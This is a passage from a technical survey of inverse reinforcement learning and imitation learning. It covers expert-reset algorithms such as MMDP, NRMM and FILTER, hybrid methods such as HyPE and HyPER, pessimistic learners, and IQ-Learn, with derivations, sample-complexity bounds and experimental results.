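where $d$ adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of state probabilities and averages them over time. The last term is a severe restriction. $V$ is at most 1, so with 50 steps, the bound is empty once $d$ reaches 0.02. The algorithm therefore competes only with policies that visit nearly the same states as the baseline. Someone with an ordinary reinforcement learning problem rarely has such a baseline. In IRL, the demonstrations come from the very policy the learner wants to match, so $d$ is zero apart from sampling error.

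A rougher baseline can still help. On a simulated two-legged robot, Bagnell and colleagues took the baseline states from a simpler controller that could already walk, and the new policy's cost per step was 31% lower.

### Moment matching by dynamic programming

IRL has no known reward, so Swamy and colleagues let an opponent choose one at every time step. Their first algorithm, moment matching by dynamic programming (MMDP), does the following for each $t$, starting with the last:

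1. Put the learner in a random expert state from step $t$.
2. Take a random action, then follow the policies already chosen for later steps until the task ends. Store the trajectory, and repeat from step 1 until there are enough.
3. Choose the policy $\pi_t$ that minimises the worst-case gap. The gap is the expected return after the expert's action minus the expected return after the policy's action, under whichever candidate reward makes this difference largest.

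This produces a separate policy for each time step. Let $\bar\varepsilon$ be the average of the gaps, each divided by $T$. The learner's total reward is then at most $\bar\varepsilon T^2$ below the expert's.

For each time step, MMDP needs on the order of

$$\log\!\Big(\frac{|\Pi|\,|\mathcal F|}{\delta}\Big)\,\frac{T^3|\mathcal A|^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

interactions to reach error $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, where $\mathcal F$ is the class of rewards. The factor $|\mathcal A|^2$ arises because the stored actions are random and the learner has to reweight them to evaluate a policy. One factor of $T$ is the length of a rollout. The other $T^2$ comes from the range of the returns, but the proof does not need it, because the definition of the error already divides returns by $T$.

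With two actions, a horizon of 50 and an error of 0.1, the published bound gives $5\times10^7$ interactions per time step, or $2.5\times10^9$ in total, ignoring constants and the logarithm. Ordinary IRL needs about $2^{50}$, or $10^{15}$, in the worst case. However, an error of 0.1 guarantees nothing here. It allows a loss of $0.1\times50^2=250$, while rewards between $-1$ and 1 already limit the loss to about 100. Useful guarantees cost more:

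| Loss guaranteed to stay below | Error needed | Interactions, published bound | Interactions without the extra $T^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing useful | 0.1 | $2.5\times10^9$ | $10^6$ |
| 10 | 0.004 | $1.6\times10^{12}$ | $6\times10^8$ |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | $6\times10^{14}$ | $2.5\times10^{11}$ |

The last row uses the accuracy that the exponential lower bound refers to, since the best total reward in the tree is 1. At that accuracy and this horizon, the published bound is barely below $10^{15}$, and the omitted logarithm would cancel the difference. The advantage is clear at longer horizons. With 100 steps, the same accuracy requires about $10^{17}$ interactions by the published bound, while the exponential bound rises to $10^{30}$. These figures are also worst cases for MMDP. The backward search in the 50-step tree takes 100 attempts if the reward is on the expert's leaf.

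### Why errors can still compound

Even with expert resets, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's can still grow with the square of the horizon, because the learner improves its policy only in states the expert visited. Its rollouts may pass through other states after a mistake, but it doesn't learn to choose better actions there. In the cliff example from the comparison of imitation methods, only one of the $T$ starting points exposes a mistake in the first state, so the average error is as misleadingly small as for cloning. Swamy and colleagues use this example to prove that the quadratic bound is tight.

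Behavioural cloning has the same worst-case rate without any interaction, so the argument for MMDP depends on less extreme problems. In one example, a track has three rows, the goal is to stay in the top two, and the expert always stays in the middle. The learner's policy for the second step goes down by mistake with probability 0.1, and all later policies go straight. Cloning copies the expert on the first step and loses 4.9 on average over 50 steps. MMDP's rollouts include the second-step mistake, so it learns to go up first. A slip then only returns the learner to the middle row, and the expected loss is zero.

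This example assumes that the reward class contains only the true reward. If it also contained a reward for staying in the middle row, going up would count as a serious failure, and the worst-case criterion would favour going straight. A large reward class can therefore remove the advantage over cloning.

### One policy instead of many

A task with 1,000 steps would require 1,000 separate policies from MMDP. The second algorithm, no-regret moment matching (NRMM), trains a single policy for all steps. Each round does the following:

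1. Pick a random time and put the learner in an expert state from that time. Take a random action and follow the current policy to the end. Repeat this many times.
2. Find the reward that best separates the expert's complete trajectories from the current policy's.
3. Label each stored starting state and action with the return that followed under this reward, and add them to the data from all earlier rounds.
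4. Train a new policy to prefer the actions with the highest returns across all these data, with a bonus for randomness.

Keeping the earlier data makes step 4 a no-regret rule, so one new reward cannot change the policy too much. Each round has the same interaction bound as a time step in MMDP, and the loss is again at most $\bar\varepsilon T^2$, where $\bar\varepsilon$ is now the policy's average regret. The number of rounds depends on the problem. For many no-regret rules, this average regret falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

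Step 2 needs complete trajectories from ordinary starts, even though the policy trains from expert states. Averaging features over the reset rollouts instead gives the wrong reward. In the two-state example, suppose half the rollouts start in R, while the expert always started in L. A start in R adds one step in R, so the average is 0.5 too high, and the fit gives $\theta=0.71$ instead of 1. Complete trajectories also give a less noisy comparison than partial ones. If the rewards at different steps are independent, with variance $\sigma^2$ each, the difference between two complete 50-step trajectories has variance $100\sigma^2$. Estimating the same quantity from partial trajectories, with one pair for each starting time, gives a variance of $2{,}450\sigma^2$.

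### Mixing expert starts with ordinary ones

A learner that trains only from expert states may not learn to reach them or to recover after leaving them. The third algorithm, FILTER, therefore uses an expert reset with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise trains from states the learner reaches. FILTER is the same as NRMM when $\alpha=1$ and ordinary adversarial IRL when $\alpha=0$. The user can keep $\alpha$ fixed or lower it gradually so that the learner first finds a reasonable policy and then corrects the mistakes that compound.

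At least one of the policies FILTER produces has a loss of at most

$$\min\big(\bar\varepsilon\,T^2,\;\bar\varepsilon_{\text{RL}}\,T\big),$$

where $\bar\varepsilon_{\text{RL}}$ is the average error per step on the learner's own trajectories. This simply combines the bounds for the two extremes. It does not show that training on a mixture makes either error small, and Swamy and colleagues say they could not prove much more. On the cliff, the two terms are equal. The minimum helps only when one error is small enough to make up for its factor of $T$ or $T^2$.

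### Competing with the expert instead of finding the optimum

MMDP and NRMM also have dual versions, in which the reward player changes the reward cautiously and the policy player searches from expert states for a good policy for each reward. This search may miss the best policy for the current reward, because that policy may visit quite different states from the expert. The dual versions still work, because the learner only needs to do about as well as the expert under each reward.

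Let $f_i$ be the reward in round $i$ of $N$, and suppose the learner's policy $\pi_i$ loses at most $\varepsilon T^2$ to the expert under $f_i$. Because the reward player uses a no-regret rule with average regret $\bar\delta$, any fixed reward $f$ satisfies

$$\frac1N\sum_i\big[J(\pi_E,f)-J(\pi_i,f)\big]\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_i\big[J(\pi_E,f_i)-J(\pi_i,f_i)\big]+\bar\delta T\;\le\;\varepsilon T^2+\bar\delta T.$$

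The true reward is one such $f$, so a random choice among the learner's policies does nearly as well as the expert on the real task. In the tree, if the reward player puts its reward on a leaf the expert never visits, the expert earns nothing, so a learner that always goes left already meets the requirement.

The theorem guarantees a good policy but not a correct reward. If the learner in the two-state example copies the expert exactly, it earns as much as the expert for every $\theta$ and so meets the requirement in every round. Its features also match the expert's, so the gradient is zero and $\theta$ stays at its starting value, whether that is 0 or 5. A user who needs the reward still has to find the optimal policy for the final $\theta$ and compare it with the expert. Expert resets can speed up this search too, and they leave the optimal policy unchanged if the policy can choose its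 action separately in every state.

### What the experiments found

Swamy and colleagues tested FILTER on three simulated walking and running robots and on two large mazes where a four-legged robot must reach a goal. On the locomotion tasks, each learner got 25 demonstrations. Cloning matches the expert in that setting, so they made the tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one, but did not do this in the demonstrations. The maze tasks used existing D4RL data, with no actions replaced.

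Over 10 seeds, FILTER found good policies faster than the same adversarial method without resets in four of the five environments. That baseline was a considerably improved version of GAIL. MMDP was not tested because these tasks can last 1,000 steps.

The best reset probability, $\alpha$, depended on the task. On the locomotion tasks, $\alpha=0.5$ worked better than 1, and lowering $\alpha$ over time did not improve on a constant 0.5. In the mazes, $\alpha=1$ worked best. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a walking robot has to learn to accelerate from rest before it can copy the expert's stride, while the main difficulty in a maze is finding the goal. They recommend a higher $\alpha$ where exploration is harder.

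The plots include only the interactions used to train the policy. After every 5,000 of these steps, both FILTER and the baseline also ran four complete trajectories to update the reward, which takes another 4,000 steps if each trajectory lasts 1,000. An ordinary implementation without resets could reuse its training trajectories to update the reward, so FILTER's practical reduction in interactions may be smaller than it appears in the plots.

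### When the learner cannot copy the expert

The analysis so far assumes that the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption misspecification, and it occurs when a robot's body or sensors differ from its teacher's. Expert states can then be poor starting points for training, because the learner may be unable to reach them or to continue from them as the expert would.

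*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines when local search still works. The main obstacle is computation rather than the number of demonstrations. If the dynamics are known, a tournament between all pairs of policies can find a good one from a moderate amount of expert data, but a million policies form 500 billion pairs. For practical algorithms, the paper cites a lower bound by Jia and colleagues, which shows that without further assumptions the learner may need exponentially many queries, even if it can ask for the expert's Q-value of any action.

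Their extra assumption concerns the advantage $A_r^\pi(s,a)$, which is how much better action $a$ is than the average action of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. The completeness error is

$$\epsilon_\Pi=\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\;r}\Big(\mathbb E_{s}\big[\max_aA_r^\pi(s,a)\big]-\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\mathbb E_{s,\;a\sim\pi'}\big[A_r^\pi(s,a)\big]\Big),$$

with $s$ drawn from the expert's states. The first term is the largest possible one-step improvement, and the second is the largest improvement that the learner's own policies can make. The error can be zero even if the learner cannot copy the expert. For example, an expert may use either hand while the robot has only a right one. This does no harm if both hands do equally well under every candidate reward.

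Their algorithm, GUITAR, alternates a cautious reward update with policy search by dynamic programming. With unlimited demonstrations, $n$ reward updates and a policy-search error of $\varepsilon$, its loss is at most

$$T\epsilon_\Pi+T^2\varepsilon+T\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal R|}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate rewards. More training shrinks the last two terms but not the first. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues conclude that local search avoids quadratic growth when $\epsilon_\Pi$ stays below some constant. But with rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than $T$, so the bound is informative only if that constant is below 1. Similarly, their suggestion of setting $\varepsilon$ to $1/T$ makes the second term equal to the largest possible loss. At a horizon of 50, useful values would be more like $\epsilon_\Pi=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, which contribute 2.5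 each. Estimating $\epsilon_\Pi$ in advance is also hard, because it is a maximum over all policies and rewards.

#### Where to start instead

Bagnell and colleagues showed that policy search is guaranteed to compete with policies in its class that visit the baseline states. The natural baseline is therefore the states visited by the best policy the learner can carry out. Nobody knows this policy in advance, so Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose adding states from other data, such as imperfect demonstrations on the same robot. These data affect only where rollouts start, and the reward update still compares the learner only with the expert.

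They also give a condition under which adding $M$ such state-action pairs to $N$ expert pairs improves the bound. After cancelling common factors, it is

$$C_B\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{C}{N+M}}\Big)<1+\sqrt{\tfrac CN},$$

where $C$ grows with the logarithm of the number of policies and rewards. $C_B$ is at least 1 and measures how far the extra data underrepresent the states that matter. This condition is very demanding. If $C/N$ is 0.01, $C_B$ has to be below 1.1 even with unlimited extra data, so no important state can be much rarer in the extra data than it should be. The corollary defines $C_B$ using the best achievable policy's states, but the proof uses the expert's. When the learner cannot reach the expert's states at all, the proof's $C_B$ is infinite. The original guarantee for policy search is therefore a better argument for these resets.

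The experiments compared three kinds of start:

| Obstacle for the learner | Ordinary starts | Expert states | States of the best achievable policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A barrier blocks the expert's route through a maze | failed | failed | solved the maze |
| A time limit rules out the second half of the route | slower | slower | fastest |
| Different limb lengths and joint ranges | slower | impossible | fastest |

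These results show that the choice of starting states matters, but the last column is an ideal case because its reset states came from an optimal policy for the learner's own situation. A user who had this policy would not need to train another.

Another experiment suggests that the learner does not need every state on a good route. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues split the demonstrations in the large mazes into short and long trajectories. Resetting the learner to states from the short trajectories worked about as well as using the full set, but resetting it to states from the long ones failed. The short trajectories stayed closer to the goals, which fits the backward search in the tree, where the learner has to find the reward from nearby before it can evaluate earlier choices.

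### What the simulator has to provide

Expert resets require a simulator that can start in any chosen state and demonstrations that record enough to restore that state. For a robot, this includes velocities and the positions of all objects, so a video or a list of joint angles is usually not enough. If the learner's body differs from the expert's, as in the experiment with different limb lengths, the state may not exist for the learner.

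In a simulator with fixed starts, the learner can sometimes reach a state the expert visited by replaying the expert's recorded actions up to the chosen time. This works when the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is the same as the expert's. If a random action replaces the intended one 5% of the time, only 8% of 50-step replays execute every intended action. On a physical robot, someone would have to arrange each starting state by hand.

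### Searching near the expert without resets

Another way to keep the search local is to start from a cloned policy and look for small corrections to it. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, do this while the robot is acting. Their method, SAILOR, has four learned parts: a cloned base policy that proposes the next eight actions, a world model that predicts what will follow, a reward model that separates expert states from the learner's, and a value estimate for the end of the plan. Before each action, SAILOR runs MPPI, the sampling planner that RHIRL also uses, inside the world model. In each of six rounds, it tries 256 sets of small changes to the base policy's plan and scores them by predicted rewards plus the estimated value of the last state. This takes about 12,000 simulated steps per action, all in the learned model.

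SAILOR first runs the base policy for about 20% of the interaction budget. It then collects data with the full planner and updates the world model, value estimate and reward model. It updates the reward model once for every 100 updates of the other two, for the same reason that ML-IRL takes small reward steps. Every 10 rounds, the planner relabels the actions in recent trajectories, and the base policy trains on the new labels. This resembles DAgger with the planner as the expert, so it needs no further human input.

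On 12 simulated manipulation tasks, with between 1 and 100 demonstrations each, SAILOR consistently outperformed a cloned diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations. The gap was largest when demonstrations were scarce. On three of the tasks, giving the cloned policy 5 to 10 times as many demonstrations did not close the gap, and its performance levelled off after about 100 demonstrations. Each result is an average over three seeds.

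SAILOR saves this human effort but needs far more robot activity. On a task where the robot fits a round tool into place, it used 500,000 steps, or at least 1,600 attempts of up to 300 steps each. The comparison with another IRL method is therefore more relevant to how much interaction the inner problem requires. That method used a similar reward model but updated the diffusion policy directly by reinforcement learning, and it did not match SAILOR even with five times as much interaction. Planning alone does not explain SAILOR's gain, because performance fell when the initial runs of the base policy, the expert data from the world model's training, or the relabelling step was removed.

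The evidence about the reward is more limited. Jain and colleagues increased the number of sampled plans eightfold at test time and saw no drop in success, which suggests that the planner was not exploiting errors in the reward. But all those plans were small changes to the base policy's proposals. A new policy trained from scratch on the same reward could go much further from the demonstrations, where the reward model has had little or no training data.

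## Using expert data inside the learner's updates when resets are impossible

A physical robot usually begins every attempt from the same few positions, so it cannot start halfway along a demonstration. It can still learn from the recorded transitions, because a learner that fits a Q-function can train on steps it did not take. In the 20-level tree, suppose the current reward is on the expert's leaf. An update on the expert's last transition teaches the learner that going left there earns the reward. Each later sweep over the demonstration passes that value back one level, so after 20 sweeps the Q-function has correct values along the whole route. The learner has done this without taking a step in the environment, but it has learned nothing about the other branches.

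### Two kinds of error in a Q-function

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid RL*, analysed this mixture of recorded and new data for a known reward. For a reward $f$, without discounting or an entropy bonus, let

$$\delta(s,a)=f(s,a)+\mathbb E_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]-Q(s,a)$$

be the Bellman error. If the learner's policy $\pi$ always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the Q-values telescope along each trajectory and leave

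$$J(\pi_E,f)-J(\pi,f)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\delta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\delta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The first term is large when the Q-function undervalues what the expert did, and training on expert transitions corrects that. The second is large when the Q-function overvalues what the learner does, which only the learner's own runs can reveal. Suppose one action leads to state B, where either next action earns 1, and another leads to state C, where only one does. Demonstrations that always go to B don't show which action is right in C. Since both states can yield 1, a learner trained only on the demonstrations may go to C and choose wrongly, though a single visit to C would show which action earns 1.

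Song and colleagues' algorithm, Hy-Q, runs the current policy from the usual starting states, adds the new transitions to the recorded ones, and refits the Q-function to all of them. If the Q-function is accurate on the new runs, the policy is nearly as good as the expert; otherwise, the runs expose an error that the next fit can correct. On the video game Montezuma's Revenge, with 100,000 recorded transitions, Hy-Q learned nearly 10 times as fast as a method designed for exploration.

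Expert data must make up a fixed share of every update. If a learner starts with 64,000 expert transitions in its buffer, adds its own as it trains, and samples uniformly, the expert share falls to 6% after a million steps, and the Q-function's values can become inaccurate along the expert's route.

### Hybrid inverse reinforcement learning

In IRL the reward changes every round, so the learner needs a guarantee that covers a sequence of rewards. Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the expert-relative regret over $N$ rounds as the learner's total loss to the expert under each round's reward:

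$$\mathrm{Reg}_\pi(N)=\sum_{i=1}^N\big[J(\pi_E,f_i)-J(\pi_i,f_i)\big].$$

By the same argument as for expert resets, the learner's average loss under the true reward is at most $\mathrm{Reg}_\pi(N)/N+\bar\delta T$, where $\bar\delta$ is again the reward player's average regret. Here, though, the learner doesn't have to do well in every round. It can have a loss of 10 in one round out of ten and match the expert in the other nine, for an average loss of 1. So any reinforcement learning algorithm that competes with the expert on average can serve as the inner learner, with or without resets.

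#### The model-free version

HyPE (hybrid policy emulation) uses Hy-Q as the inner learner, with the demonstrations as the recorded data. Ren and colleagues bound its loss by the reward player's regret plus a term of order $T^2/\sqrt M$, where $T$ is the horizon and $M$ is the number of Hy-Q iterations per reward. With $T = 50$, bringing the second term below 10 takes about 62,500 iterations per reward, ignoring constants.

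The theorem's main assumptions are in its constants. One constant, the transfer coefficient, compares the Bellman error along the expert's path with the error on the recorded data. It is at most $\sqrt T$ when the data come from the expert, so enough demonstrations always provide the coverage the theorem needs. Another is the bilinear rank, roughly the number of independent ways in which the candidate Q-functions can be wrong. If the candidates can place value on any leaf of the tree, the rank is about the number of leaves, and the guarantee becomes exponential again. The theorem also assumes Bellman completeness, which means that applying the Bellman update to any candidate Q-function gives another candidate. In IRL, this has to hold for every reward the reward player may choose.

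#### The model-based version

HyPER adds resets, but only inside a learned model. Each round does the following:

1. Update the reward to separate the expert from the current policy.
2. Run the policy in the real environment and update a transition model on equal parts of learner and expert data.
3. Improve the policy inside the model, starting its rollouts in expert states.

The algorithm searches for a policy in the model and uses the real environment only to test policies. The loss is at most $(\bar\varepsilon_\pi+2\sqrt{\bar\varepsilon_M})\,T^2+\bar\delta T$, where $\bar\varepsilon_\pi$ is the error of the policy search and $\bar\varepsilon_M$ is the model's average KL error per step. At a horizon of $T=50$, keeping the model's contribution below 10 requires $\bar\varepsilon_M<4\times10^{-6}$, so the bound is useful only for a nearly perfect model.

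#### Experiments

Ren and colleagues tested HyPE and HyPER on four MuJoCo robots with 64 demonstrations each and occasional random actions, as in FILTER's tests. HyPE ran for a million steps and HyPER for 150,000. Both approached expert performance faster than behavioural cloning, ordinary adversarial IRL and FILTER, with larger gains on harder robots. Ren and colleagues suggest that both beat FILTER because they use the expert's actions as well as its states.

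The harder test used the large mazes from FILTER's experiments. Ordinary adversarial IRL and FILTER both scored zero. Ren and colleagues explain that FILTER's best earlier maze results had also relied on hybrid training, which the earlier paper didn't mention explicitly, so those results are weaker evidence for resets alone than they appeared. HyPE made some progress but did worse than cloning unless it could also reset the real environment. HyPER beat cloning without real resets and reached cloning's level with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with resets needed.

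HyPER's result depended on a lot of data. It pretrained its model on 80,000 recorded transitions, because samples of 10,000 or 25,000 barely covered parts of the maze. With only five demonstrations on the MuJoCo tasks, HyPER did poorly, while HyPE was still the fastest of the model-free IRL methods. SAILOR, the planner of Jain and colleagues, also trains its world model on mixed data but works with very few demonstrations, perhaps because it first collects many runs of its cloned policy.

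### Expert replay and expert Q bootstrapping

*Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) proposes two changes to soft actor-critic, which trains a Q-network and a policy network side by side. One, expert replay bootstrapping, fills half of each training batch with expert transitions, labelled with the current reward. HyPE's implementation does much the same, so HyPE's theory also gives some support to expert replay.

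Expert Q bootstrapping changes the target that the Q-network fits on those transitions. The ordinary target values the next state by an action $\tilde a$ drawn from the learner's policy:

$$f(s,a)+\gamma\big[Q(s',\tilde a)-\beta\log\pi(\tilde a\mid s')\big].$$

If the policy lags behind the Q-network, $\tilde a$ may be a poor action, and the target is then too low. The demonstration also records the expert's next action $a'_E$, so the new target uses both:

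$$f(s,a)+\gamma\,\beta\log\big(e^{Q(s',a'_E)/\beta}+e^{Q(s',\tilde a)/\beta}\big).$$

This is the soft value of a choice between the two actions. At temperature 1, if the expert's action is worth 10 and the policy's is worth 2, the bracketed value is about 10 instead of about 2. In a toy tree, the change helped most when the policy learned slowly.

On the MuJoCo tasks, Wu and Choudhury counted the iterations that maximum entropy IRL needed to reach a given share of the expert's return:

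| Task | 70%: original | 70%: replay | 70%: replay and Q bootstrapping | 90%: original | 90%: replay | 90%: replay and Q bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 126 | 83 | 7 | over 200 | 140 | 19 |
| Half-Cheetah | 245 | 234 | 115 | 331 | 299 | 180 |
| Walker | 296 | 160 | 88 | over 438 | 207 | 98 |
| Ant | 242 | 129 | 93 | over 284 | 165 | 121 |

With both changes, the learner reached 70% between 2.1 and 18 times as fast. On Half-Cheetah, replay alone saved less than 10%, so nearly all the gain came from the new target.

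Each iteration uses 5,000 steps for policy training and another 10,000 for the reward update. Reaching 90% on Hopper with replay alone therefore took 2.1 million steps, of which 700,000 were policy training. Wu and colleagues report the same replay figures, obtained with 16 demonstrations per task.

Q bootstrapping also failed once, with a version of f-IRL on Walker, where it lowered the divergence that the algorithm was minimising but did not raise the robot's return. Wu and Choudhury suspect that divergence and return were poorly related on that task.

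### Pessimistic inner learners

Even with expert transitions in every batch, a learner may try each branch of the tree before it accepts that the others are worthless. Wu and colleagues therefore use offline RL algorithms, which stay close to a dataset by giving low values to actions outside it. In the general form they describe, the Q-function minimises

$$\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))-Q(s,a)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[\delta_\pi(s,a)^2\big],$$

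where $\mathcal D$ is the dataset and $\delta_\pi$ is the Bellman error for the current policy. The first term lowers the value of the policy's actions relative to the recorded ones, and the second keeps the values consistent with the recorded rewards and transitions. The policy then maximises the same difference in value. In the tree, no demonstration goes right, so going right gets a low value and the learner goes left without checking the other leaves.

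The learner still runs in the real environment, and its runs join the dataset. Wu and colleagues counted the iterations needed to hold 90% of expert performance for five iterations in a row, using 64 demonstrations per task. Soft actor-critic with expert replay was the baseline:

| Inner learner | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic with replay | 148 | 92 | 597 | 113 |
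| CQL | 99 | 48 | 107 | 52 |
| IQL | 78 | 180 | 6 | 16 |
| AWAC | 141 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| LB-SAC | 25 | 150 | 34 | 26 |

CQL, which penalises unfamiliar actions directly, was faster than the baseline on every task. IQL and LB-SAC were slower on Half-Cheetah. Algorithms that did well in offline RL also tended to do well inside IRL. However, the correlation of 0.61 accounts for about 37% of the variation, so offline rankings are only a rough guide. In a small maze, CQL reached 97% of expert performance, compared with 74% for cloning and 21% for soft actor-critic with replay.

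### When pessimism harms recovery

A learner that avoids unfamiliar states may not know what to do when something pushes it into one. Wu and colleagues tested this on Half-Cheetah by replacing 1% of actions with random ones. CQL, which is pessimistic about unfamiliar actions, reached 107% of expert performance, compared with 100% for soft actor-critic and 78% for behavioural cloning, so pessimism did no visible harm. But the random actions also occurred during training, so the learner could practise recovering from them.

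Kolev, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Imitation Learning with Conservative World Models*, developed CMIL, a pessimistic method that trains its policy inside a learned model. It fits several transition models and subtracts a penalty wherever they disagree. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, point out that the cautious policy also collects the real data, so it rarely visits the states just off the expert's path, and the model stays inaccurate there. If a disturbance makes a state 50 times as common as in ordinary runs, the model's average error after the disturbance can be up to 50 times as large. If ordinary runs never visit the state, the average error on those runs gives no bound on the model's error there.

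Their method, RECON, keeps the cautious policy for the task and adds a second policy that only collects data. In a 500-step episode, this explorer takes over for 15 bursts of 10 steps. It earns a bonus for reaching states where the models disagree, but only if the main policy can return from there to expert-like behaviour within five simulated steps. Since CMIL and RECON use the same objective for the policy they deploy, the comparison tests the effect of data collection:

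| Task and measure | Method | Undisturbed | Random noise | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, return | CMIL | 906 | 863 | 409 |
| | RECON | 909 | 882 | 596 |
| Point maze, success | CMIL | 41% | 42% | 30% |
| | RECON | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Closing a tap, success | CMIL | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| | RECON | 70% | 75% | 85% |

Hopper gives the clearest evidence about recovery, because the two methods perform equally well there without disturbances but differ under delay. In the other two tasks, RECON was already much better without disturbances. Over eight tasks and three kinds of disturbance, with three seeds each, RECON did better in 19 of 24 comparisons and worse in four. It did worse at opening a drawer under sudden pushes, where its success fell to 93% while CMIL stayed at 100%. When RECON explored every uncertain state, without the recoverability condition, its performance fell later in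 training, most clearly on a walking robot and in the point maze.

Pessimism is also a poor choice when the learner cannot do what the expert did. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that can't jump high enough to dunk a basketball and has to make a layup instead. A learner that avoids everything outside the demonstrations would keep attempting the dunk.

### What each method needs from the data

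| Method | What the demonstrations must cover | What the learner's runs must cover | Effect on the inner solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert replay, including HyPE | the expert's states and actions | wherever the Q-function is too optimistic | none, if the Q-function is flexible enough |
| Expert Q bootstrapping | the same, with consecutive actions | the same | changes values along the demonstrations |
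| HyPER | enough transitions to model the dynamics near the expert | states its own policies reach | model errors affect the policy |
| Pessimistic Q-values | a route the learner can follow | states it may reach after a mistake | lowers the value of unfamiliar actions |

The last column matters when the goal is to recover the reward. Expert replay keeps the Bellman equation, which holds for every real transition whoever made it, but pessimism changes the equation and so biases the fitted reward, as the uncertainty penalty did in offline ML-IRL. In the two-state example, if pessimism lowers the value of heading for L by 0.3 because the expert heads there less often, the fit returns $\theta=0.67$ instead of 1. The final check against the expert therefore needs an inner solution computed without pessimism.

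### Signs of overfitting to expert transitions

Expert transitions are reused in updates far more often than the learner's own. If half of each 256-transition batch comes from 64 demonstrations of 1,000 steps, a million updates use each expert transition about 2,000 times. With five demonstrations, they use each one about 25,600 times.

The most direct warning sign is a Q-function that predicts a higher return than the policy earns. By the telescoping argument, the predicted value of the starting state minus the policy's actual return equals the second error term. Both numbers must use the current reward, and the entropy bonus if there is one. A large positive gap alongside small Bellman errors on the demonstrations means that the Q-function fits the expert's path but overvalues the learner's.

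Wu and Choudhury saw a related problem when they trained on expert transitions alone. Performance fell, which they attribute to value estimates rising everywhere because there was no learner data to lower them outside the demonstrations. Training with no expert data was also worse than an even mixture. Expert shares of 25%, 50% and 75% worked about equally well, so a user who sees value estimates drifting upwards can lower the share without much risk.

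A learned model is best judged by its error on fresh transitions, grouped by their distance from the expert's states. Average error on the training buffer can mislead. In the point maze, RECON's average error was 25% higher than CMIL's because its buffer contained more unusual states, yet RECON succeeded more than twice as often. A few test runs with small random pushes or delayed actions check directly whether the learner can recover, provided it did not train with the same disturbances.

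## Learning a Q-function in place of a reward

HyPE and the other hybrid learners keep both a reward model and a Q-function, and they retrain the Q-function whenever the reward changes. The soft Bellman equation makes one of the two redundant. Getting Q from a reward means solving the equation, but getting a reward from Q takes only a subtraction. At temperature 1, which applies throughout this section,

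$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}[V_Q(s')],\qquad V_Q(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

IQ-Learn, Garg and colleagues' method, therefore searches over Q-functions instead of rewards. Any Q it tries already solves the inner problem for the reward $r_Q$, so the method needs no inner loop.

Garg and colleagues credit Dvijotham and Todorov (2010) with a similar inversion for linearly solvable problems, in which the agent sets the next-state probabilities directly and is penalized for departing from default probabilities.

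### One maximisation instead of two players

For a fixed policy $\pi$, the inverse soft Bellman operator is

$$(\mathcal T^\pi Q)(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}[V^\pi(s')],\qquad V^\pi(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)].$$

Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix that averages over the next state and the policy's next action. Setting $r=\mathcal T^\pi Q$ and rearranging gives

$$Q=\log\pi+(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}(r-\log\pi).$$

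The inverse exists because $\gamma<1$, so every reward corresponds to exactly one Q-function and the search over Q misses nothing.

With the signs that IQ-Learn uses, the IRL objective is $\max_r\min_\pi\langle r,\mu^E-\mu^\pi\rangle-H(\pi)$. Replace $r$ by $\mathcal T^\pi Q$. Along the learner's own path, the reward and entropy terms telescope to the value of the starting state, which leaves

$$\max_Q\min_\pi\;\langle\mathcal T^\pi Q,\mu^E\rangle-\mathbb E[V^\pi(s_0)].$$

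The policy now appears only through $V^\pi$, always with a minus sign. In every state, $V^\pi$ equals $V_Q$ minus the KL divergence of $\pi$ from the softmax policy $\pi_Q=e^{Q-V_Q}$. The softmax policy therefore gives the highest $V^\pi$ in all states at once and solves the inner minimisation. Substituting it leaves a single function to maximise:

$$J(Q)=\langle r_Q,\mu^E\rangle-\mathbb E[V_Q(s_0)].$$

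$J$ is concave because the log-sum-exp is convex and is subtracted. A learner can maximize $J$ by gradient ascent without solving a Bellman equation.

### Why the objective is blind to state-only shifts

Computing the rewards from the Q-values in the two-state example recovers the correct rewards. The reward is $13.07-0.9\times13.41=1$ for staying in R and $12.07-0.9\times13.41=0$ for moving from L. Adding 5 to both Q-values in L is potential shaping, so the policy stays the same, but the implied rewards become 0.5 for staying in L, 5 for moving from L, 1 for staying in R and $-3.5$ for moving from R.

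$J$ does not change either. If the expert starts in L, its expected reward rises from 6.40 to 11.40 and the value of L rises from 12.41 to 17.41, so the difference stays at $-6.01$. Kang proves that adding any function $c(s)$ to Q leaves $J$ unchanged, because the expert's expected reward and the starting value both change by the average of $c(s_0)$.

The reason is that $V_Q$ also telescopes along the expert's path, which turns the objective into

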